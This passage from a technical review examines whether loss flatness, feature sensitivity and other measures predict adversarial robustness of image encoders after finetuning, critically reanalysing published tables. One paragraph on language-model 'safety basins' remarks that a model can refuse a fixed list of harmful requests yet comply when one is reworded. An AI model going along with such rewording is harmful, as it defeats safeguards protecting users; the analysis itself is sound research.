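However, the bound starts from the loss on clean images, so *D* has to account for most of the increase in loss that an attack causes. WiSE-FT changed its weights by only 8% and still had no robust accuracy. A small weight change in a flat region doesn't help if the attack changes the features a lot.

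### Flattening the loss during pretraining

A closer test of the proposal is to flatten the loss during pretraining and then measure robustness after SLF. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning*, did this as part of a larger method. They pretrained ResNet-18 encoders with an adversarial contrastive loss and made three additions:

- a contrastive loss on clean views
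- sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), applied only to that clean loss
- a discriminator, which is a small network that tries to tell the features of attacked images from those of clean ones, while the encoder learns to make them look alike

They then tested SAM and the discriminator separately on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under PGD-20 with the usual limit of 8/255.

| Pretraining | SLF | ALF |
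|---|---|---|
| Adversarial and clean contrastive losses | 40.91 | 45.16 |
| With SAM | 41.04 | 45.37 |
| With the discriminator | 41.51 | 45.52 |
| With both | 41.69 | 46.19 |

SAM improved robust accuracy in all four comparisons. The largest gain was 0.67 points, under ALF with the discriminator. Under SLF, the gain was only 0.13 points without the discriminator and 0.18 with it, or 13 and 18 of the 10,000 test images. The table doesn't include variation across repeated runs, and differences between implementations can be much larger than these gains. For example, Tran and colleagues report 39.76% under AutoAttack for AdvCL on CIFAR-10 with SLF, nearly three points below the figure from Fan and colleagues.

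These small gains don't rule out a larger effect of flatness. SAM flattened the clean contrastive loss, while the proposal concerns the adversarial loss of a classifier. The main results also omit flatness values, so we can't tell how much flatter SAM made the encoders.

Tran and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using SAM. Their bound on the adversarial loss after linear finetuning has the form

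$$\Big[\max_{\|\theta'-\theta\|\le r} L_{\text{con}}(\theta') + B\Big]^{1/2}\Big[1+\sqrt{D_{\text{feat}}}\Big]$$

where *L*_con is the clean contrastive loss on the training data, *r* is the size of the neighbourhood that SAM searches, *B* collects terms that depend on the number of weights and training examples, and *D*_feat is the largest difference that any permitted attack can create between the features of clean and attacked images. SAM lowers the maximum in the first bracket, but if attacks can move the features a long way, the second bracket stays large.

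The bound is also too loose to guarantee anything for a real network. With 11 million weights and 50,000 training examples, the first bracket contributes a factor of over 100, even if *r* is as large as the whole weight vector. By comparison, a classifier that gives ten classes equal scores has a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3.

### Transfer to another dataset

Tran and colleagues also transferred encoders from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, but they compared only complete methods. After SLF, AdvCL reached 24.06% accuracy under AutoAttack, and AdvCL with all their additions reached 24.82%. Any of the additions could have caused this increase.

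The gain in robust accuracy might also come from better classification in general, since clean accuracy rose from 69.01% with plain AdvCL to 74.19% with the extended version. Of the images each model classified correctly without an attack, the extended version still classified a slightly smaller share correctly under AutoAttack (33.5%, against 34.9% for plain AdvCL).

None of the experiments in this section isolates the effect of flattening on robustness transfer between datasets. Tran and colleagues could have come close by also transferring the encoder they trained with SAM but without the discriminator.

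### Robust critical finetuning

A more practical use of flatness is deciding which part of a robust model to finetune. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Hu et al., 2023) proposes RiFT, a method for improving a robust model's clean accuracy by finetuning only the layer whose weights matter least for robustness.

They measure how much each layer matters with module robust criticality (MRC). For layer *i* with weights θᵢ, it is

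$$\mathrm{MRC}_i = \max_{\|\Delta_i\|_2 \le 0.1\,\|\theta_i\|_2} \rho(\theta+\Delta_i) - \rho(\theta)$$

where ρ is the adversarial loss and Δᵢ changes only that layer. This is the worst-case flatness measure from Stutz and colleagues, applied to one layer at a time with a much larger limit. RiFT works as follows:

1. Attack the training images with PGD-10 and save the results.
2. For each layer in turn, freeze the others and change the layer's weights to raise the loss on the saved images as far as possible, by up to 10% of the layer's length. The rise in loss is the layer's MRC.
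3. Choose the layer with the lowest MRC and finetune it on clean images for ten passes, with all other layers frozen.
4. Mix the original weights θ_AT with the finetuned weights θ_FT:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{AT}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{FT}}$$

5. Keep the mixture with the highest clean accuracy whose robust accuracy is no more than 0.1 points below the original. The best α was usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

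In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, layers differed widely in how much the worst-case change to their weights reduced robustness. For one layer, that change raised the adversarial loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. For another, it raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, to nearly zero.

On CIFAR-10, RiFT raised this network's clean accuracy from 81.46% to 83.44%, while robust accuracy under PGD-10 went from 53.63% to 53.65%. Across three architectures and three datasets, clean accuracy rose by 0.48 to 2.53 points and robust accuracy never changed by more than 0.1 points. Accuracy on images with corruptions such as noise and blur rose by 0.56 to 2.16 points. Zhu and colleagues say the method also preserves robustness under AutoAttack.

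The stable robust accuracy isn't strong evidence for flatness, because step 5 requires it. With any layer, one can preserve robustness by choosing a small enough α. The evidence has to come from comparing layers:

| Layers finetuned | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46 | 53.63 |
| Lowest MRC | 83.44 | 53.65 |
| Highest MRC | 83.36 | 52.48 |
| Last layer (linear head) | 83.35 | 52.75 |
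| All | 83.56 | 52.66 |

The flattest layer gave the best result, as the proposal would predict, but the comparison may favour that layer. Its row matches the result after step 5, whereas the other finetuned models apparently did not go through that step, because their robust accuracies are below 53.53%, the lowest value it allows. Comparing every option at the same clean accuracy would be fairer.

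The worst change to the most critical layer destroyed almost all the network's robustness, but finetuning that layer reduced robustness by only 1.15 points. Finetuning therefore did not move the weights far in the most damaging direction. Zhu and colleagues point out that few directions have large curvature, so finetuning may largely miss them. Worst-case flatness seems to show which layers are safest to finetune, but it greatly overstates the harm from finetuning the others.

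The RiFT paper proves that MRC is an upper limit on how much the adversarial loss can rise when a layer changes by up to 10%, which follows directly from MRC's definition as a maximum. The guarantee doesn't extend to RiFT, because RiFT doesn't enforce the 10% limit during finetuning and estimates MRC with a search that can miss the true maximum. Reusing the saved attacks lowers the estimate further.

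The approach also fails when more than one layer is finetuned. With the two flattest layers, robust accuracy fell to 52.47%, lower than after finetuning the whole network. Zhu and colleagues explain that MRC tests each layer with the others held fixed. Changes to two layers can reinforce each other. For example, if moving two weights by *u* and *v* raises the loss by (*u* + *v*)², a change of 0.1 in either one alone raises it by 0.01, but the same change in both raises it by 0.04.

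RiFT also allows a rough test of whether flatter models are easier to finetune safely. Zhu and colleagues applied it to a network trained with adversarial weight perturbation, which should be flatter than one with ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this network gained only 0.39 points of clean accuracy, compared with 1.98 for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, it gained 2.04 points, compared with 1.64. Robust accuracy changed by at most 0.05 points in all four cases. Flattening the network therefore didn't consistently increase the clean accuracy that finetuning could add while leaving robustness nearly unchanged.

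These experiments support a narrower version of the proposal, that changing a flat layer is safer than changing a sharp one within the same network and task. They don't test transfer to a new task, which would also require some changes to RiFT because a head for different classes has no counterpart in the original network to mix with.

### Preserving flatness across successive tasks

Incremental learning is closer to transfer because the model has to learn new classes without losing its robustness on old ones. In *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) split CIFAR-10 into five two-class tasks and trained a ResNet-18 on them in turn. They argue that robust models lose their flatness as they forget old tasks, and they designed a method, FLAIR, to prevent this.

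The flatness here is in the inputs, not the weights, so the experiments don't test the proposal by Fan and colleagues. Cho and colleagues measure how much the model's response to small image changes differs from what it was when the model first learned a task:

$$\mathrm{GF}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i}\big\|\nabla_x f_T(x)-\nabla_x f_i(x)\big\|_2$$

GF stands for gradient forgetting, *T* is the number of tasks, *D*ᵢ is the test data for task *i*, and *f*ᵢ is the model just after it learned that task. A companion measure does the same for second derivatives. Both measure change rather than sharpness, so a model whose input surface became flatter over time would also have a high GF.

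Computing these derivatives during training would take too much computation, so FLAIR uses the difference between the model's outputs on an attacked image and on the clean original. For a small attack δ, this difference is approximately

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_x\,\delta$$

where *H*ₓ is the Hessian with respect to the image. FLAIR adds a penalty when this difference changes from the previous model to the current one. It also trains the new classes without altering the scores of old ones, and keeps those old scores close to the previous model's.

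The table shows how the flatness penalty affects results on CIFAR-10 when the model can't store any images from earlier tasks. The last column is the change in PGD accuracy on each old task since the model learned it, averaged over the old tasks.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Change on old tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate class scores | 40.24 | 15.84 | −28.41 |
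| With flatness penalty | 43.64 | 17.02 | −22.09 |
| Separate class scores and data augmentation | 40.23 | 18.07 | −33.79 |
| With flatness penalty | 44.22 | 20.46 | −24.66 |

The penalty reduced forgetting both with and without data augmentation. It also raised clean accuracy by three to four points, so some of the gain under attack may come from better retention of the old classes. Without augmentation, about 39% of the correctly classified images stayed correct under AutoAttack, with or without the penalty. With augmentation, the penalty raised that share from 44.9% to 46.3%.

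Preserving input gradients (a low GF) has little relationship with robustness across the ten baseline methods. Rank correlations calculated from the published figures are about 0.1 with accuracy under AutoAttack and close to zero with preserving robustness on old tasks. Adding FLAIR and its version with augmentation raises these correlations to about 0.5 and 0.4, so the relationship depends mostly on the method that Cho and colleagues designed to preserve the gradients.

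The near-zero correlations are weak evidence against a link. Eight of the ten baselines lost between 67 and 74 points of robust accuracy on old tasks, leaving little variation for GF to predict.

### Flattening before pruning and finetuning

Pruning removes most of a network's weights to make it smaller. Adversarial pruning tries to do this without losing robustness, usually by pretraining a robust network, choosing which weights to keep, and adversarially finetuning those. The dataset stays the same, but the weights change far more abruptly than in ordinary finetuning.

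Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, worked with two existing methods, HARP and HYDRA, that learn an importance score for every weight and keep the weights with the highest scores. Small changes in the scores can matter a lot. If a method keeps two weights out of three and their scores are 0.90, 0.51 and 0.50, raising the last score by 0.02 swaps one weight for another. S2AP therefore flattens the adversarial loss as a function of the scores:

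$$\min_s\ \max_{\|z_l\|\le\gamma\|s_l\|}\ \rho\big(w\odot M(s+z)\big)$$

Here *w* holds the pretrained weights, *s* the scores, and *z* a damaging change to the scores, whose length in each layer *l* is at most a fraction γ of the scores' length. The mask *M* is 1 for weights to keep and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Training follows the same steps as adversarial weight perturbation but applies the damaging change to the scores. After choosing the mask, S2AP finetunes the remaining weights with adversarial weight perturbation.

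After finetuning on CIFAR-10, S2AP improved accuracy under AutoAttack in 23 of 24 comparisons, by 0.18 to 1.31 points. The results on SVHN were less consistent. With HYDRA and a WideResNet, S2AP raised robust accuracy by 11.2 points when pruning removed 99% of the weights but lowered it by 5.1 points when pruning removed 95%. Piras and colleagues chose γ for the highest robust accuracy, which may make S2AP look slightly better than it is.

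These final results combine flattening over scores with flattening over weights. To separate the two, Piras and colleagues measured robustness before finetuning and also tried perturbing the weights instead of the scores while choosing the mask. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as percentage accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | Weights removed | No flattening | Perturbing weights | Perturbing scores |
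|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 80% | 48.88 | 47.32 | 49.55 |
| HARP | 90% | 49.42 | 47.80 | 49.60 |
| HARP | 95% | 49.04 | 46.91 | 48.43 |
| HARP | 99% | 40.99 | 40.35 | 41.86 |
| HYDRA | 80% | 48.56 | 46.12 | 48.98 |
| HYDRA | 90% | 47.41 | 45.19 | 48.06 |
| HYDRA | 95% | 45.55 | 42.77 | 45.61 |
| HYDRA | 99% | 35.15 | 34.34 | 36.74 |

Perturbing scores helped in seven of the eight cases. In all eight, perturbing weights gave a worse result than no flattening, by 0.64 to 2.78 points. At this stage the weights stay fixed and only the mask changes, so flatness over the weights may be the wrong thing to optimise. Piras and colleagues suggest that perturbing scores works better because it makes the choice of mask more stable.

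By the same reasoning, flatness should help robustness transfer most when it is measured over what finetuning will change. SLF changes only the head, while the encoder's weights stay fixed, as the weights do in this mask search.

### Safety basins in language models

Peng and colleagues (2024) perturb the weights of language models to gauge whether their safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, will survive finetuning. They call the region of weight space where that behaviour holds up a "safety basin". The idea resembles the flatness proposal, and the displacement argument applies more naturally here than under SLF because full finetuning moves the weights. But a wide safety basin is not evidence that adversarial robustness will transfer to a new task. One can measure refusals on a fixed list of requests, whereas measuring robust accuracy involves searching for the most damaging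 version of each input. A model could refuse every request on the list, before and after finetuning, and still comply when someone rewords one of them. The language model also only has to keep refusing harmful requests as it did before, but an image classifier with a new head has to be robust on new classes.

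## What else predicts robustness after finetuning?

SLF keeps the encoder's weights fixed, so it is more natural to measure how far an attack on an image moves the encoder's features than to measure flatness. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues measured this movement with the adversarial sensitivity score, the main alternative to flatness as a predictor of robustness transfer.

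### How the sensitivity score works

For an encoder *g* and *n* images, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

To compute it, one takes images from the new task, uses PGD to perturb each image so that its features move as far as possible from where they started, and averages the distances. Because the attack targets the features instead of a classifier's loss, it needs no labels or classification head and can be run before finetuning.

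The score limits how much an attack can raise the loss of a linear head. Suppose an attack moves the features by a distance *d*. Each class score is the dot product of the features with that class's weights, so it changes by at most *d* times the length of those weights. Cross-entropy can rise by up to twice the largest change in any score, because the attack may lower the correct score and raise the wrong ones. Averaged over the images, this gives

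$$\text{adversarial loss} - \text{clean loss} \;\le\; 2\,\max_j \|W_j\|_2 \; S$$

where *W*ⱼ holds the head's weights for class *j*.

The bound is loose. For an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100 and given a new head for CIFAR-10, *S* was 0.98 and the longest weight vector had length 4.4, so the bound on the gap was 8.6, while the measured gap was 0.74.

Nern and colleagues argue for keeping the head's weights small because they appear in the bound. When they refitted this head with a penalty on large weights, the longest vector shrank to 2.1 and the gap to 0.46. But they report only losses for the penalised heads, and the smaller gap may partly reflect less confident predictions.

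A second theorem avoids this problem because it concerns labels instead of losses. If *f*ⱼ is the score for class *j* and the classifier chooses class *c*, no permitted attack can change that choice as long as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\|W_c-W_j\|_2}$$

The right side is the distance from the image's features to the nearest boundary between classes. For example, if the top two classes score 5 and 3 and the difference between their weight vectors has length 4, the boundary between them is (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5 away. An attack that moves the features by at most 0.4 can't reach it, while one that moves them by 0.8 might, depending on the direction.

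Every image that met this condition kept its label under attack, but the condition missed many robust images. In the CIFAR-10 example, 13.4% of images met it and 42.2% were robust. The condition also isn't a practical certificate, since PGD can underestimate how far the features can move. It requires a fitted head, so unlike the score, it can't predict robustness before finetuning.

### Tests of the score under SLF

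The main experiments used two adversarially trained networks, one pretrained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of places such as forests and streets). All finetuning used clean data. The table gives accuracy in percent, and robust accuracy was measured under the PGD-20 attack.

| Pretraining | New task | Score before finetuning | Clean, SLF | Robust, SLF | Robust, full finetuning |
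|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 | 42.2 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0 | 56.2 | 40.0 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4 | 15.8 | 38.4 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 63.5 |

We can't compare the two encoders directly, because the attack limit was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and only 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder. Nern and colleagues lowered the limit for ImageNet because enlarging small pictures to 256 × 256 pixels creates blocks of identical pixels.

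Under SLF, the score orders the three tasks correctly for the ImageNet encoder but not for the CIFAR-100 encoder. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, Fashion-MNIST has about twice the score of CIFAR-10 but higher robust accuracy. Its higher clean accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because the model also kept a larger share of its correct answers under attack on Fashion-MNIST (67%) than on CIFAR-10 (60%).

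Nern and colleagues recommend comparing the score on the new images with the score on the pretraining images, which was 1.0 for CIFAR-100 and 1.27 for ImageNet. A much higher score on the new images suggests that robustness won't transfer. Robustness did mostly disappear in the two cases with scores of 15.7 and 53.2. So the score can give a rough warning, but these six pairs don't show that it can rank cases with similar scores.

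The comparison also helps with a scaling problem like the one that affects Hessian eigenvalues. Multiplying all of an encoder's features by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten leaves the classifier unchanged but makes the score ten times as large, so raw scores from different encoders are not comparable.

A finer test used blurred and noisy versions of CIFAR-100 with the CIFAR-100 encoder. As the corruption grew, the score rose from 0.835 to 1.195 and robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.5%. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from the published figures for the original images and the six corrupted versions, is −0.96. This is the best evidence that the score predicts robustness, though it comes from one encoder and variants of one dataset.

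Image size complicates the picture. Nern and colleagues repeated the transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 with the images enlarged less:

| Image size | Score | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 15.7 | 92 | 16 |
| 128 × 128 | 12.7 | 86 | 57 |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2 | 64 | 48 |

From the first row to the second, the score fell by a fifth while robust accuracy more than tripled. The smallest images had the lowest score but not the highest robust accuracy, because the classifier mislabelled more of them to begin with.

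All of these tests keep the encoder fixed and vary the images, which helps someone decide where to use a given model. There is less evidence on how to choose between models. Nern and colleagues compared untrained, ordinarily trained and adversarially trained versions of a small network on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes. At a limit of 16/255, their scores were 29.25, 23.80 and 2.29, respectively. The adversarially trained version had by far the smallest rise in loss under attack, relative to the size of the head's weights, on all four tasks. The ordinarily trained version had a lower score than the untrained one, but did better on only two of the four tasks.

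The score has a weakness: it measures how far the features move but not where they end up. A move of 2 is probably harmless if the nearest image of another class is 10 away, and dangerous if that image is 1 away. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (2022) also evaluates encoders without labels, and covers attacks that make an encoder give similar features to two different concepts.

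### Training the head or training everything

Under full finetuning, the score measured beforehand no longer predicted robustness. The ImageNet encoder had the worst score on Fashion-MNIST, but its robust accuracy rose from 0% under SLF to 63.5% under full finetuning. The CIFAR-100 encoder had the best score on CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 3.9%.

Nern and colleagues found a plausible explanation when they recomputed the score after finetuning. It had fallen from 53.2 to 9.0 in the Fashion-MNIST case and risen from 0.98 to 8.93 in the CIFAR-10 case. Full finetuning on clean images can make an encoder less sensitive when its features fit the new images badly, and can ruin features that were already stable.

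They suggest that a high score may indicate when full finetuning will preserve more robustness than SLF. Full finetuning beat SLF in all three ImageNet cases and lost in all three CIFAR-100 cases. But the ImageNet cases also had a much lower attack limit, a different architecture and larger images, and any of these could explain the difference. The 63.5% is accuracy at 1/255, so it doesn't show that standard full finetuning preserves robustness at the usual 8/255.

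Hua and colleagues also found that the results depended on the task when they finetuned robust transformers on clean images in six ways. On Caltech256, training only the head kept at least 20 points more robust accuracy than any other method, at similar clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it had no clear advantage and its clean accuracy was lower, probably because the frozen features fit those images less well.

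### Weaknesses inherited from ordinary pretraining

A pretrained model can also pass on vulnerabilities. Networks often rely on non-robust features, patterns that help with ordinary accuracy but that an attacker can alter with tiny changes. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary ImageNet models finetuned on seven datasets with networks trained on those datasets from scratch.

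On Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs, full finetuning reached 89.78% clean accuracy, compared with 60.62% for training from scratch. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 was highest for training from scratch, at 40.23%, followed by full finetuning at 15.70% and training only the head at 3.38%. The three methods ranked in the same order for robustness on all seven datasets.

The attack was very weak. Zhang and colleagues give its perturbation limit as 0.5 without a unit, but an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network kept 57.33% accuracy under it, which suggests 0.5/255. Under AutoAttack, the network trained from scratch was still more robust on six datasets, but on Flowers the finetuned network had higher accuracy, 11.35% compared with 3.48%.

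To check that the vulnerabilities came from pretraining, Zhang and colleagues built universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on most images. Patterns made for the pretrained model also fooled the finetuned models but barely affected the networks trained from scratch. Because such patterns depend on the network they are made for, this is fairly direct evidence that the finetuned models inherited the vulnerabilities.

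They also measured the "steepness" of the features, which is how far the features move divided by the size of the change to the image. It is closely related to the sensitivity score. On a dataset of letters, an ImageNet encoder scored 367.4 and an encoder trained on the letters scored 32.9. To reduce steepness directly, they added a steepness penalty to full finetuning of adversarially pretrained ImageNet models. Robust accuracy rose on all seven datasets, by 0.6 to 22.5 points, while clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points.

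This experiment is better evidence for sensitivity than a correlation, since it changes the sensitivity and then measures robustness. But computing the penalty requires attacking the images throughout finetuning, so the method is much like adversarial finetuning and probably takes a similar amount of compute.

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) offers one theoretical explanation of why adversarial pretraining avoids the problem, using a simple network whose inputs are mixtures of a few hidden features. Clean pretraining can produce an encoder on which a head trained with clean data isn't robust. If adversarial pretraining makes each neuron respond to a single hidden feature, the head inherits robustness from pretraining. The result covers heads on frozen encoders and doesn't involve flatness.

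### How much the starting head matters

Two runs that start from the same encoder can end with very different robustness, which limits how well any measurement of the encoder can predict it. Hua and colleagues showed this by changing only the initial head. Their method first trains the head on adversarial examples with the encoder frozen, then continues with AFF. This raised average robust accuracy under PGD-10 across five datasets from 40.04% for AFF with a random initial head to 46.25%, and clean accuracy from 76.28% to 84.01%.

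Robust accuracy rose by 20.8 points on Stanford Dogs and 6.3 on Caltech256, but by less than two points on each of the other datasets. Stanford Dogs takes its photographs from ImageNet, so the pretrained features already suited it. The adversarially trained head alone scored 45.45% there, and AFF raised this only to 45.57%. The better head seems to have helped on that dataset mainly by stopping AFF from damaging a good encoder.

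The same experiments suggest another predictor, which is how well clean SLF does compared with standard full finetuning. Hua and colleagues defined

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{acc(SLF)}-\mathrm{acc(full)}}{\mathrm{acc(full)}}, \qquad R = \frac{\mathrm{rob(ALF)}-\mathrm{rob(AFF)}}{\mathrm{rob(AFF)}}$$

where acc is clean accuracy and rob is robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ALF reached 37.30% robust accuracy and AFF 59.12%, so *R* is −0.37. On Stanford Dogs, the figures were 45.45% and 24.79%, so *R* is 0.83. Across 51 models, *A* and *R* had a Pearson correlation of 0.896.

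So two clean finetuning runs can indicate whether ALF or AFF will work better, which saves some adversarial training, but they don't indicate which encoder to choose. The 51 models also came from only five datasets, and differences between datasets could produce much of the correlation.

The ranking of finetuning methods can also change with the attack limit. Under AutoAttack on Stanford Dogs, ALF beat every other method that started from a random head at 4/255, but fell behind most of them at 8/255. Hua and colleagues think this is because pretraining used attacks of 4/255. Sensitivity or flatness measured at one limit could likewise give a misleading prediction of robustness at another.

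### Robust finetuning from an ordinary model

Most published models have had no adversarial training, so engineers may have to add robustness during finetuning. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) applied AFF to six such models on five datasets. With a fixed perturbation limit, many runs barely learned the new task. A Swin transformer finetuned on aircraft photographs with a limit of 4/255 reached only 7.7% clean accuracy.

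Their remedy is to raise the limit gradually. In a run of 50 passes over the data:

1. Train on clean images for the first 12 passes.
2. Raise the limit steadily from zero to its target between passes 12 and 37.
3. Keep it at the target for the rest of the run.

This raised the Swin transformer's clean accuracy on aircraft to 73.8% and its robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. The gradual schedule improved clean accuracy in every comparison, but at 4/255 the fixed limit gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of 30 comparisons.

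The schedule can also change which pretrained model does best. The table gives robust accuracy (%) at 4/255 for three versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The attack is AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically.

| Pretraining | Limit during finetuning | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fixed | 4.50 | 61.54 | 43.20 |
| Ordinary | Gradual | 38.00 | 61.45 | 57.70 |
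| CLIP | Fixed | 2.50 | 42.13 | 1.60 |
| CLIP | Gradual | 50.70 | 52.68 | 74.10 |
| Adversarial | Fixed | 62.00 | 67.11 | 68.40 |
| Adversarial | Gradual | 49.70 | 66.89 | 63.90 |

On Cars, the CLIP model was the worst of the three with a fixed limit and the best with a gradual one. A predictor that uses only the pretrained models gives one ranking, which can't be right for both schedules. Adversarial pretraining was still best on the other two datasets. The Cars result is an exception to Hua and colleagues' conclusion that a small robust model is a better starting point than a large ordinary one.

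Ngnawé and colleagues also recorded how many passes through the training data a model needed before its validation accuracy exceeded 5%. This delay correlated above 0.9 with how far the model's final clean accuracy fell below what standard finetuning achieved. It predicts failed adaptation more than lost robustness, and measuring it requires starting the finetuning run.

They explain the failures by the shape of the loss surfaces around an ordinary pretrained model, where steps that reduce the clean loss tend to increase the adversarial loss. This explanation concerns the slopes of the surfaces, and they did not measure flatness.

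Unequal tuning can also distort rankings. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) optimised the training settings separately for each configuration, whereas earlier benchmarks used the same settings for all. A model can look like a poor starting point because the shared learning rate doesn't suit it.

### Evaluations from 2026

Newer evaluations also find that the most robust model depends on the task. John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, finetuned three ordinary ImageNet networks on clean data. ResNet-50 had the highest accuracy under PGD attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while MobileNet-V2 had the highest on MNIST.

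Their figures call for some caution. At the mildest settings, ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.44% on clean images to 49.39% under PGD and 51.15% under random noise. PGD should lower accuracy much more than random noise does, so the evaluation may have a problem. The project was also small and did not test any predictor.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) studies attackers who know a public encoder but not the task it was finetuned for. It cites an earlier adversarial finetuning method that raised robust accuracy against such attacks from 35.58% to 62.28% but cut clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. Its own defence combines two adversarially finetuned encoders with one trained only on clean local data, and favours whichever is more confident.

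Despite the title, clean accuracy fell for 4 of 11 pretraining methods, by up to 3.83 points, with encoders pretrained and finetuned on CIFAR-10. The attackers also know less than those used for the PGD figures above, so the robustness results aren't comparable with those figures. The finished system contains an encoder that didn't exist when the user chose the pretrained models, which complicates prediction.

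*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) is a theoretical study of robustness without finetuning. It considers simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed. With enough layers, adversarial pretraining approaches the best possible robustness on new tasks from the family it covers, which ordinary pretraining can't do even with unlimited data. The tasks are simple synthetic classification problems, so it's unclear how much of the result carries over to images.

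### Comparing the predictors

The sensitivity score takes much less computation than flatness. For 1,000 images, it requires 20,000 image gradients with PGD-20, while the average-case flatness estimate from Stutz and colleagues requires 400,000.

| Predictor | When it is available | Labels | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatness of the adversarial loss | Before finetuning on the old task, or after fitting a head to the new one | Yes | Three slices under SLF |
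| Sensitivity score | Before finetuning | No | Useful warning under SLF, no relationship under standard full finetuning |
| Clean accuracy of SLF against full finetuning | After two clean runs | Yes | Predicts whether ALF beats AFF |
| Delay before learning starts | During AFF | Yes | Predicts lost clean accuracy for ordinary models |
| Robust accuracy after SLF | After SLF | Yes | Direct measurement for SLF, poor guide to AFF among the five methods that Fan and colleagues compared |

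The distance between the pretrained model's features for the old and new datasets is another predictor that needs no labels or attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that a larger distance generally went with a greater loss of accuracy under attack. They tested this on ordinary ImageNet models with full finetuning, so it can help identify risky tasks but not choose between robust encoders.

Someone who has labels and plans to use SLF can probably predict robustness best by running SLF and attacking the resulting classifier. Training a head is quick, and a PGD-20 attack takes about as many gradients as computing the sensitivity score. The score is more useful when labels don't exist yet.

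It is still unclear whether flatness helps predict robustness once sensitivity is known. The four finetuned CLIP models from Chopra and colleagues can't be used to answer this, because flatness and sensitivity rank them in the same order. To separate the two, one would need to take encoders that they rank differently, such as a flat encoder with sensitive features and a sharp encoder with stable ones, and finetune both in the same way.
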